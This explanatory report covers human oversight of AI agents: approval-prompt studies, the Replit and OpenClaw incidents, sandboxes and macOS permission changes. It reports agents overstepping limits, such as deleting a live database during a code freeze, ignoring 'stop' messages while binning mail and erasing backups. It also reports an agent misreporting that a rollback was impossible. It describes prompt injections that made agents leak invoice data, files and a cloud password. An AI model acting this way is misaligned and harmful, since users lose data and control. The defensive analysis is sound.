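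Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants code that visibly failed the tests. In the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the extra care people take after a failure may not last long.

Passing tests can reassure people much as green ticks do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Tests are a sensible way to save time, but they can catch only problems that someone thought to test for.

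### Right answer, wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that evaluates how well agents do routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the laboratory's accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's work.

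This result is compatible with the findings of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants made mistakes because they paid attention to the process. The biologists examined what the agent had actually done with the data, while those participants often judged whether a description of the steps sounded sensible. A summary stating that the agent had compared average speeds with the light on and off would also have sounded sensible. The biologists also knew the proper method, unlike many users of agents.

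Experts can sometimes find a quick check that makes a full review unnecessary. For a task about leg movements, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate when a fly walks, so if they don't, an earlier step in the analysis went wrong. Passi and Singh want developers to show users a few signs like this one instead of everything the agent does.

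Even a good sign can fail to reveal errors. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is off by one frame, but the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh conclude that companies shouldn't leave oversight to individual users. Developers should make it easy to trace each part of a result back to the work behind it, and employers should give the people responsible enough time, training and authority to stop the agent. Their fieldwork shows how such errors escape notice, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

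### Approving the plan in advance

A user who corrects a plan before the agent starts can prevent a mistake instead of having to find it afterwards. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in planning also helps people judge how far to trust an agent. In the study, 248 people did six simulated tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, with an agent based on GPT-3.5. Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

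He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated about 50 per cent of the time in all four groups, no better than chance. Participants who couldn't edit the plans were no more suspicious of flawed plans than of good ones, distrusting about 13 per cent of each.

This measure is rather strict, because a flawed plan can still work. He and colleagues classed the plan for paying the credit card bill as flawed, but the agent paid the bill correctly 78 per cent of the time with nobody intervening. But people also trusted a plan that could not work. When asked to make two currency exchanges, the agent put both into one step and then carried out only one. It failed every time unless someone edited the plan, yet no more than 20 per cent of the participants who couldn't edit the plan distrusted it.

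Editing raised the success rate for the currency exchanges from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But participants also edited the three good plans and made them worse on average. Taking part in planning did not improve people's judgement in this study, and it took more mental effort and left them less confident in the plans.

Correcting the agent while it worked was more useful in one task. The agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) similarly reports that 16 people using a spreadsheet agent step by step found errors that a review at the end would have missed. Both studies suggest that people judge an action better when they can see its result, though step-by-step supervision loses much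 of the time an agent is supposed to save.

Newer agents write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so their plans should contain fewer flaws. But the remaining flaws could be harder to notice because of the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear.

Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans, but their reasons may have little to do with safety. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study often changed plans to suit their own preferences. If Claude Code's users rejected plans purely on taste, they would also reject about 39 per cent of the dangerous ones by chance, and the agent's revised plans might still contain the dangerous steps. Only a test with planted dangerous plans could show whether users reject those more often than harmless ones.

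Even a perfect plan is a poor guide to how well the agent will carry it out. In the study by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan ended in a wrong result.

### A permitted e-mail that completes a forbidden transfer

Some harmful actions look harmless unless the user knows what the agent did earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to e-mail the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send e-mail, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But if the user approves, the auditor receives the data the user wanted to withhold.

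The same thing can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a business whose policy is to escalate any account with three or more material exceptions (irregularities big enough to matter). An agent working through an account makes a series of judgement calls, for instance that a discrepancy in a building's floor area is too small to count. Each call is within the agent's authority, so someone who checked each step separately would find nothing wrong. But by the end only one exception remains, so the software doesn't escalate the account, and it never reaches the person who should have decided.

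Hossain and colleagues tested fuller prompts on 80 volunteers, split into four groups that each saw a different display. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The first group saw a short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt. The second also saw the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third saw all of this plus the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

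The fourth group saw the same facts as the third in a display called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quoted the restriction, highlighted the relevant log events, and showed their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment contained material from the raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer that material to the auditor. It did not label this a violation of the user's rule, so people still had to decide whether it was one.

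| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

With the ledger, people refused 76 per cent of unsafe requests, up from 45 per cent with the short description, and 14 per cent of harmless ones, up from 8 per cent. They became more inclined to refuse in general, but that can't explain most of the improvement, because refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. They also answered 82 per cent of questions about the requests correctly, compared with 57 per cent with the short description. In these respects the result is more encouraging than that of Chrome's redesigned SSL warning, which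 made people turn back more often but hardly improved their understanding.

### More information or better organisation

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which organised the same facts. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Better organisation probably helped, but the study is too small to rule out that it made no difference.

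The evidence that organisation saves time is somewhat better. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. But they took at least twice as long with either display as with the short description, and found both considerably more demanding.

This extra time would add up if every action needed approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of which is unsafe (an invented figure). If people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the ledger would add 4.7 hours of reading and lead them to refuse 58 more harmless requests. It would also raise the chance of stopping the unsafe one from 45 to 76 per cent. That is probably worthwhile only where an unsafe request could do serious harm, and approval fatigue would reduce the benefit.

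The ledger didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the ledger and the log. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest adding a small diagram.

A clear statement of consequences could also mislead people if it were wrong. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed a false one. The green ticks in Magentic-UI's redesigned display are a reason to worry that they wouldn't. Hossain and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by having separate software record what the agent does, so the display doesn't rely on the agent's own account. They also let people open the events behind each statement.

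### Using the same evidence to block actions

If software can work out that a file contains forbidden data, it can also stop the agent from sending the file. Hossain and colleagues tested this without human reviewers. Their software recorded which files the agent had used to make other files, compared each important action with the user's restriction, and blocked the action if it would break the restriction or the record was incomplete.

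The number of attacks that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 of 120 runs (43.3 to 5.0 per cent) with an agent based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58 to 7 with one based on Qwen3-8B. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the volunteers, because in about half of the attack runs the agent never proposed anything unsafe. The first agent proposed something unsafe in 58 runs, of which 6, or about 10 per cent, ended in harm. The volunteers approved 24 per cent of unsafe requests even with the best display.

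In a separate test, the software detected 86 per cent of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20 per cent when the researchers removed its running record of those steps. An automatic check that looks at one action at a time therefore misses much the same kind of violation as a person reading a conventional prompt does.

The software also needs a clear restriction to enforce and access to everything the agent does. A rule such as "summary totals only" is fairly easy to check, but many users never state one. Against attacks designed to evade it, the software detected 75 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers hid some of the agent's activity from the software, it detected 64 per cent. It also blocked whatever it couldn't classify, so the agent completed only 77 per cent of its harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing those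 uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. People would then receive fewer requests, and the software would already have stopped the clear violations.

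## Instructions the agent did not keep: the Replit database and the OpenClaw inbox

The software that Hossain and colleagues built checked an agent's actions against the user's restriction. Many agents have no such check, so when a user types "don't change anything until I say so" and the agent agrees, whether the restriction holds depends on the agent alone. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's database despite instructions like this, and in February 2026 another cleared out much of a safety researcher's inbox.

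### Nine days with Replit

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests, a practice called "vibe coding". It advertised itself as the safest place to do this, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, used Replit to build an app for that community. By 17 July he had run up more than $600 in extra charges in three and a half days and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

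On 18 July, Lemkin said on X that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

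Lemkin's company wrote that he had given eleven warnings, in capital letters, about the freeze. The Register reports that he mentioned the eleven warnings in a video about other errors, such as the agent filling a database with 4,000 fictional people, so they may not all have been about the freeze.

The agent could delete the live data because the app had only one database. SaaStr says the team never imagined that the version they were experimenting with shared its database with the live one. The agent needed to be able to change that database to do its work, and the same access let it delete the live records.

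When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission after its queries came back empty, and that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Asked to rate the damage, it gave itself 95 out of 100. It also told him that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the restore function, called rollback, had worked. He kept using Replit and on 20 July tried to impose another freeze, which he said the agent broke within seconds.

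Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and wrote that this should "never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Over the weekend, Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and live use. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without risking the user's code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

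The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It noted that he hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it questioned whether a quickly built pet project should be called "production". Masad's statement confirms the deletion, but without the prompts, outsiders can't check how clearly Lemkin worded the freeze.

### Three minutes with OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can message from their phones. Summer Yue, director of alignment (research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, ran it on a Mac mini. The agent had helped her sort a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

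The agent began moving messages to the bin in bulk. Yue posted screenshots of the conversation, which Willison (2026) described on his weblog. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", covered everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes herself.

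Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. According to Futurism, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", and said it had binned and archived hundreds of messages. People can usually retrieve e-mail from a bin or archive, but reports from Fortune, Windows Central and Tom's Hardware don't mention whether Yue did.

Her typed commands failed because they weren't on OpenClaw's list of phrases that make the software abort the agent's work, a reason users could hardly have guessed. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" was already on the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The software would have enforced that command, but it seems likely that "Stop don't do anything", typed into the same box, reached the model as ordinary conversation and was treated only as a request. Release notes from OpenClaw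 (2026), for a version numbered 24 February, add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. They don't mention Yue, but she had posted her screenshots the day before, so her experience probably prompted the change.

OpenClaw's help page now lists all three of Yue's phrases. Each works only when it is the entire message, so a longer message such as "stop deleting my e-mail" would presumably still go to the model. According to the page, users who want to end a background process should ask the agent to do it.

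### Why an instruction can fail

A language model chooses each action by processing all the text it has been given, including the user's messages, files of standing instructions and the results of earlier commands. The user's restriction is part of that text. Training makes a model likely to follow the restriction, but nothing blocks a command that violates it unless the developer adds a separate check.

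The model can misread the restriction, for example by taking a "code freeze" to cover the program but not the database. Other text can also outweigh the restriction. An empty result looks like a fault, and an agent whose job is to fix faults may try to fix it. Yue suspected something similar, telling other users that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

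Yue's main explanation was that the agent had lost her instruction to wait. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything the agent reads takes up space there, so a large inbox fills it quickly. OpenClaw then condenses the older text, as Claude Code does, in a step called compaction. Yue thinks this step dropped her instruction, while the agent kept clearing the inbox.

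If Yue is right, her weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was small and presumably never triggered compaction. She said the agent had gained her trust on unimportant mail and that she had become overconfident. Her trust fit the agent's behavior in short sessions, but she extended it to a long one.

Compaction doesn't explain everything, though. Yue's messages from 6:01 onwards were new, so the agent could hardly have lost them that way. The model may not have received them until it finished its current work, or it may have received them and carried on.

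An enforced limit doesn't depend on what the model remembers. The table compares it with an instruction at the moments that mattered.

| Moment | With an instruction | With an enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Replit agent issues a command that deletes live data | The database accepts the command | The database refuses, because the agent's account can't change live data |
| OpenClaw issues a command to bin hundreds of messages | The mail service accepts the command | The mail service refuses, because the agent may only read this inbox |
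| Yue types "Do not do that" | The model probably gets the message as text, and the agent carries on | OpenClaw recognises the phrase and aborts the work |

Software could also have enforced Yue's request as she meant it, by holding each deletion until she pressed a button to approve it. People approve too many of these requests, as the coding experiments found. But Yue objected within a minute of asking what was going on, so she would probably have refused a request to delete everything.

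The Replit case was harder because experiments and live records shared a database, so a rule that protected the records would also have stopped the agent from building the app. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration that let the agent write to live resources during a development task. Replit had to put experiments and live records in separate databases before it could keep the agent out of the live one.

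### The agent's own words

An agent that replies "Understood, I'll ask first" gives its user a strong sense of control. People have some reason to rely on a colleague who says this, because the colleague will probably remember the promise and would be embarrassed to break it. A model can write the same reply even when the instruction is about to drop out of its context window. The reply shows that the model has processed the request, but it is weak evidence of what the agent will do 200 steps later.

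Apologies have the same weakness. Shortly before Lemkin discovered the deletion, he had the agent write an apology for its earlier mistakes, and he thought the apology contained lies or half-truths. OpenClaw's agent apologized to Yue and said it wouldn't happen again. It also wrote a rule into its memory file to show her the plan and get her approval before acting. The rule was more useful than the apology because text in this file survives compaction. The agent called it a hard rule, but it was still text that the model could misread or give less weight than something else.

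If Replit's agent deletes a database and promises to be more careful, restoring the database can remove the promise too. The company's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint, including the agent's conversation.

Agents' explanations of their mistakes are also weak evidence. A model asked why it did something produces a plausible account that may not describe the actual cause. Many reports about Replit used the word "panicked", which came from the agent. The OpenClaw agent's reply, "Yes, I remember", doesn't refute Yue's theory that compaction removed her instruction, because her question had just reminded the agent of it.

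The agent's false report about the restore function could have done more damage than the deletion. SaaStr says the report nearly prevented the recovery, and blames the error on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. The report made things look worse than they were, so it wasn't reassuring, but Lemkin accepted it for a while because the agent sounded as if it knew. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous before an action than after it, because a user may approve a deletion that the agent wrongly says is reversible.

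Lemkin told Fortune he had learned that all AI systems "lie", and that he would now challenge what the agent told him. He also said the same things would still have happened. He probably now has a better sense of how far to trust the agent, which would help him recover from another deletion but not prevent one.

### Whose mistake it was

Some readers blamed the users. Replit had documented its restore function. Commenters scolded Yue for putting an important rule in the chat, where compaction could remove it, and she called this a "rookie mistake" herself.

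This is partly fair, because both users gave an agent more access than the task required or than they understood. But Yue is an AI safety researcher, and if she could miss the difference between a rule in the chat and a rule in a file, ordinary users will probably miss it too. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, made a similar point at a technology conference. She used "accountability laundering" to describe companies excusing themselves by blaming the algorithm, and called for audits that trace what an agent did and who was responsible.

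An agent's apology can make that excuse easier. When the Replit agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work, the message drew attention to the agent's conduct and away from the shared database. Masad, to his credit, treated the deletion as something the product should have made impossible.

### What instructions are good for

An instruction takes a few seconds to type, requires no technical knowledge, and can express wishes that a fixed rule can't. Wang and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an agent may safely delete all the `.tmp` files in a project. A program can match the file names, but whether anyone needs the files depends on how the user works. Yue's request that the agent suggest messages to delete also called for judgement about each one, and it had worked well for weeks.

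Two incidents can't show how often agents break instructions, because users rarely post about it when an agent waits as asked. According to The Stack, the Replit agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic has since replaced both with more capable models. Anthropic's newer models resisted nearly all the prompt injections in the Trajectory Labs tests, but neither Lemkin nor Yue reported an attack.

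An agent that almost always follows instructions may still not be reliable enough for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent follows an instruction 99.9 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and has 1,000 independent opportunities to break it. The chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A single lapse matters far more when the instruction protects a live database than when it sets the tone of e-mails.

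Users can make instructions more durable by writing them in files the agent rereads. VelvetShark, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, recommends this but warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and that real safety needs permission gates and restrictions on tools. Yan cites Yue's experience to make the same distinction.

Users still tell Replit's agent in plain language what they want, but Replit's documentation states that the agent can no longer modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. If this limit had existed in July 2025, the live records would have survived the command even if the agent had ignored all of Lemkin's warnings.

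The limit has a gap when the user publishes the app. If the agent has removed a column from the development database, Replit makes the same change to the live one. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the safety of the live data again depends on whether the user reads a prompt. If the agent has only renamed a column, the user has to confirm that it is a rename, or Replit drops the data in it.

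## Sandboxes and narrow access: limits that do not depend on the user's attention

Replit protected its customers' live data by taking away the agent's ability to change it. A sandbox similarly restricts an agent's access to files and network connections across a whole computer, without asking the user to approve each use. If this works, a stronger limit can also interrupt users less, which would contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that stronger guarantees require more effort from users.

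### One command in a sandbox

Claude Code originally relied on permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced a sandbox as an alternative in October 2025. The sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network connections by default, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The boundaries can be set for particular folders and network hosts (InfoQ, 2025). The operating system enforces them, so they hold even if a prompt injection has misled the model.

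Suppose Claude runs `npm test`, which starts the project's test script, and an attacker has tampered with that script. The script reads the source code and saves its results in the project folder. The sandbox allows both, so the user sees no prompt. The script then tries to delete the user's holiday photos, but the operating system blocks the deletion because the photos are outside the project folder. The script also reads a file containing a cloud password, since commands can read files, but the connection fails when it tries to send the password to the attacker. If the user had approved `npm test` in manual mode, with no sandbox, the script would have deleted the photos and stolen the password.

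The file and network restrictions depend on each other. If the script could write anywhere, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and have that program send the password. But neither restriction protects the project folder. The sandbox would let the script delete all the source code there, so the user needs a backup.

### Fewer prompts and better protection

Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents. But fewer prompts may leave people more alert, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

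A sandbox clearly improves protection against some kinds of harm. The testers refused about 14 per cent of dangerous commands, while a working sandbox stops every attempt to write outside the permitted folders. However, commands that do damage inside those folders now run without a prompt. The average user probably loses little, having refused so few dangerous commands anyway, but a developer who read every prompt loses the chance to refuse them.

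An internal Anthropic test in February 2026 shows why limits outside the model help. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine instructions into Claude Code. The prompt included a request to read the employee's cloud password and send it to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes would have had little basis for flagging it. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network connections would have stopped it.

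OpenAI's Codex also runs most actions in a sandbox without approval. When Michael and Roesner examined it in May and June 2026, it asked the user by default for permission to take the other actions. Automatic review was off until the user turned it on, and then it applied to every tool in the session.

Both agents are evidence that an agent can become more constrained and easier to use at the same time, but mainly for work with an obvious boundary, such as a project folder. Exceptions to the sandbox still depend on the user. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox checks whether each command has to run inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get a command past this check.

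Anthropic chose a stricter design for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. The first version ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could reach only a folder the user had chosen and a settings folder, and no part of the software could grant exceptions. Anthropic later moved the agent out of the virtual machine because Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start, but the commands the agent writes still run inside it.

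### Why agents want the whole disk

Many desktop agents ask for access to far more than a single folder. On a Mac, an app normally needs permission to read folders such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads. Full Disk Access bypasses these controls and exposes nearly everything, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple says it exists so that backup apps can work properly.

People use it much more widely. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, mentions giving it to disk utilities and a design app to avoid repeated permission requests. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) says granting it is usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble with a protected folder, but warns that this can leave many apps with access they don't need. When narrow permissions are too tedious to use, people may therefore grant broad ones instead.

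Broad access also lets an agent do more tasks. An agent that can read every message and file can find a receipt even if the user doesn't know where it is. Agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Meta's Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*.

Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had read his messages although he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that he must have opted in. According to Heer, Muse needed both Full Disk Access and its own Messages Connector setting to read messages. Aten said he had declined the connector but later found it switched on. Whoever is right, macOS would no longer have protected the messages once Muse had Full Disk Access, so the only remaining barrier was a setting in Muse itself.

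### Apple's warnings and Apple's limits

On 2 October 2026, Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people to risks they did not fully understand. It promised to require "very explicit user action", according to the notice in No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing a Warning*. Apple cited the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason.

Until then, granting access had been easy. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that when an app tried to read a protected file, macOS refused and added the app to a list in the settings with its switch off. The developer only had to persuade the user to turn the switch on.

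Apple released the new design on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the steps. The default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user selects. To grant full access, the user must click "Bypass System Protections", then a separate red "OK" button for each type of data, then a button to turn on the access. They must also enter their password and confirm once more. Afterwards, a red stop sign stays beside the app in the settings.

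Apple also changed the permission that lets one app control others, so users can now choose which apps an agent controls, for example Mail but not Messages, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. They can also require the agent to ask every time, and an indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another.

The changes differ in what happens when the user stops paying attention.

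| Change | What happens if the user isn't paying attention |
|---|---|
| Warnings with red "OK" buttons | The user clicks through them, and the app gets everything |
| Access to chosen folders | macOS still keeps the app out of other protected folders |
| Control of chosen apps | macOS still stops direct control of the others |
| Asking every time | The user approves out of habit |
| Menu bar indicator | The agent carries on |

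The limits constrain the app. The warnings inform people and may also lead more of them to choose the limits. "Choose Folders" could steer people toward limited access, much as the prominent safe button in Chrome's redesigned warning steered people to the safe option, and unlike that button it lets the user continue the task. The row of red buttons is less promising, because extra clicks did little to stop people in Firefox and someone who has already decided to install an agent may treat the buttons as part of the installation.

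Some testers have already complained that they can't dismiss the indicator even for apps they trust, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Users can also easily stop noticing an indicator that is nearly always on.

The changes apply only to new requests. An agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it, so the people who prompted Apple's concern get no extra protection unless they review their settings. The third developer version appeared on 30 November, according to AppleInsider's *Third developer betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 are out now* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that this version removed switches that turned off some of the new protections, and that Apple should release the finished update in December.

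### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

It is easy to specify which folders an agent may access, but other wishes need more work before software can enforce them. Michael and Roesner compared 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026 by how they carry out three steps: stating a policy, translating it into a form the software can use, and enforcing it.

Suppose a user wants an agent to share their passport details only with airlines. Depending on the system, they might type the request as a sentence, choose from a menu or write a rule in a special language. The software then has to turn this into something it can check, such as a list of websites that may receive the passport number. When the agent tries to submit a form, ordinary code can compare the address with the list, an AI model can judge whether to allow the submission, or the software can ask the user.

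Deterministic enforcement, in which the same rule and action always give the same result, makes a system predictable but doesn't correct a bad rule. If an AI model wrongly adds a ticket reseller to the list when it translates the sentence, the code will let the agent send the passport details to the reseller every time.

Of the 21 proposals, 12 reduced the effort of specifying a policy, 11 used formal rules (rules in a language precise enough for software to check), and 12 had deterministic enforcement. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully combined all three, but they list one system, FORGE, in all three groups and don't explain why it falls short. This may be because FORGE uses an AI model to translate the user's words into rules. None of the proposals came with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

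Michael and Roesner think the combination is achievable because several systems already have two of the three properties. That is an encouraging sign that such a system can be built, but they compared designs and did not measure how much harm the systems prevent or how people cope with them.

The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined tended towards one of two extremes. In its chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and users could not turn this off. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, it had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot sometimes let an AI reviewer decide without telling the user. Michael and Roesner argue that such products create an appearance of control while reducing users' actual control. The commercial agents did better at letting users change their minds, which only six of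 the 21 proposals clearly allowed.

### What narrow access costs

Someone has to set these limits. On the Mac, an app can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones it can access, so developers have to write instructions for users to follow in the settings. Tsai points out that this takes more steps than before. Apple advises users who don't know which folders to choose to contact the developer, which few people are likely to do before trying a new agent.

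An agent with restricted access may fail at legitimate work. A sandbox that blocks the network also blocks a test that needs to download a component. An agent looking for a receipt will miss it if the user forgot to give it access to the right folder. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubts that apps will work with every combination of permissions users might choose.

Boundaries can also be too coarse. Apple offers no read-only option, so an agent that only needs to read a folder may also be able to change it. Tsai wants one as both a user and a developer, because asking for more access than an app needs may scare people off. Cowork does offer read-only folders, as well as folders where the agent can write but not delete.

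Each failure gives the user a reason to add another folder or website, but users seldom have an equally strong reason to remove one. Removing access can also be difficult. Michael and Roesner found that a Cowork session kept its permissions as long as it stayed in the app's history. The only permanent ways they found to withdraw access to a folder were to use the operating system's features, where available, or to uninstall the app.

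Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps that software out, so administrators have to rely on logs they retrieve afterwards.

### Harm inside the boundary

Suppose an agent is allowed to e-mail only one accountant, and it attaches another client's records by mistake. The limit on recipients doesn't stop the message, because the address is correct. Stopping it would require a rule about the message's contents, which is much harder to state.

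An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Cowork's sandbox let the agent connect to Anthropic's servers, which the agent needs to work. Someone outside the company showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for those servers. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list.

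Anthropic fixed this by checking whose key each request uses, and now advises treating an approved address as permission to use every function available there. A short list of approved services can therefore allow much more than it appears to. For example, access to an e-mail service includes the ability to write to anyone unless something else restricts it.

### Undo and delay

Some of this damage can be undone if the software keeps a copy, for example by moving deleted files to a bin or saving the old version before each change. Undo counts as a constraint because it reverses actions the agent should not have taken. The user has to act only after something has gone wrong, when the damage is often easier to recognise than it was from the command beforehand.

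Undo works as an enforced limit only if the agent cannot destroy the saved copies, including files in the trash. BGR's *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* reports that Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, erased both the live database and the backups of a startup called PocketOS. Cowork's no-delete setting removes one way to lose files, but an agent with write access may still be able to overwrite a file with useless content, so users still need earlier versions.

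Delaying execution helps with actions that are hard to reverse. The software could hold outgoing e-mails for half an hour, or collect an agent's purchases and place them together in the evening. The user could then review ten actions in one sitting, with the day's results in front of them, instead of answering ten interruptions. But the delay protects only people who notice a mistake in time, and it rules out urgent tasks such as booking the last seat on a train.

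Neither method helps once the accountant has read the wrong client's records. A bank may refund a mistaken payment, but a fraudster won't return the money. A restored database will lack anything customers entered after the last backup. Permanent disclosures and payments therefore justify stricter limits in advance, while most edits to a document don't.

### When a sandbox reassures too much

A sandbox gives people a good reason to relax, and Anthropic says a tight boundary lets users reduce their oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, most practitioners said they granted requests more readily in an isolated environment. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how much the sandbox covers and how careful they were before.

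Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions and a sandbox stops half of them (both figures are invented). Without the sandbox, a user who catches 14 per cent of the actions lets 86 through. With it, 50 get through if the user stops checking altogether, which is an improvement unless they also give the agent at least 72 per cent more work. A careful user who catches 80 per cent lets 20 through without the sandbox, so they would be worse off if having one made them stop checking and let 50 through. If they stayed as careful as before, 10 would get through.

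People may also misjudge when the protection starts and ends. Claude Code shows the question "Do you trust this folder?" before it begins work in a new project. Researchers found that an attacker could hide a command in the project's settings that ran before the question appeared, so answering "no" could not prevent it. Anthropic has since changed the order. In Cowork, a message about permission to delete files suggested that the permission would end with the task, but when Michael and Roesner reopened the old session, it still had the permission.

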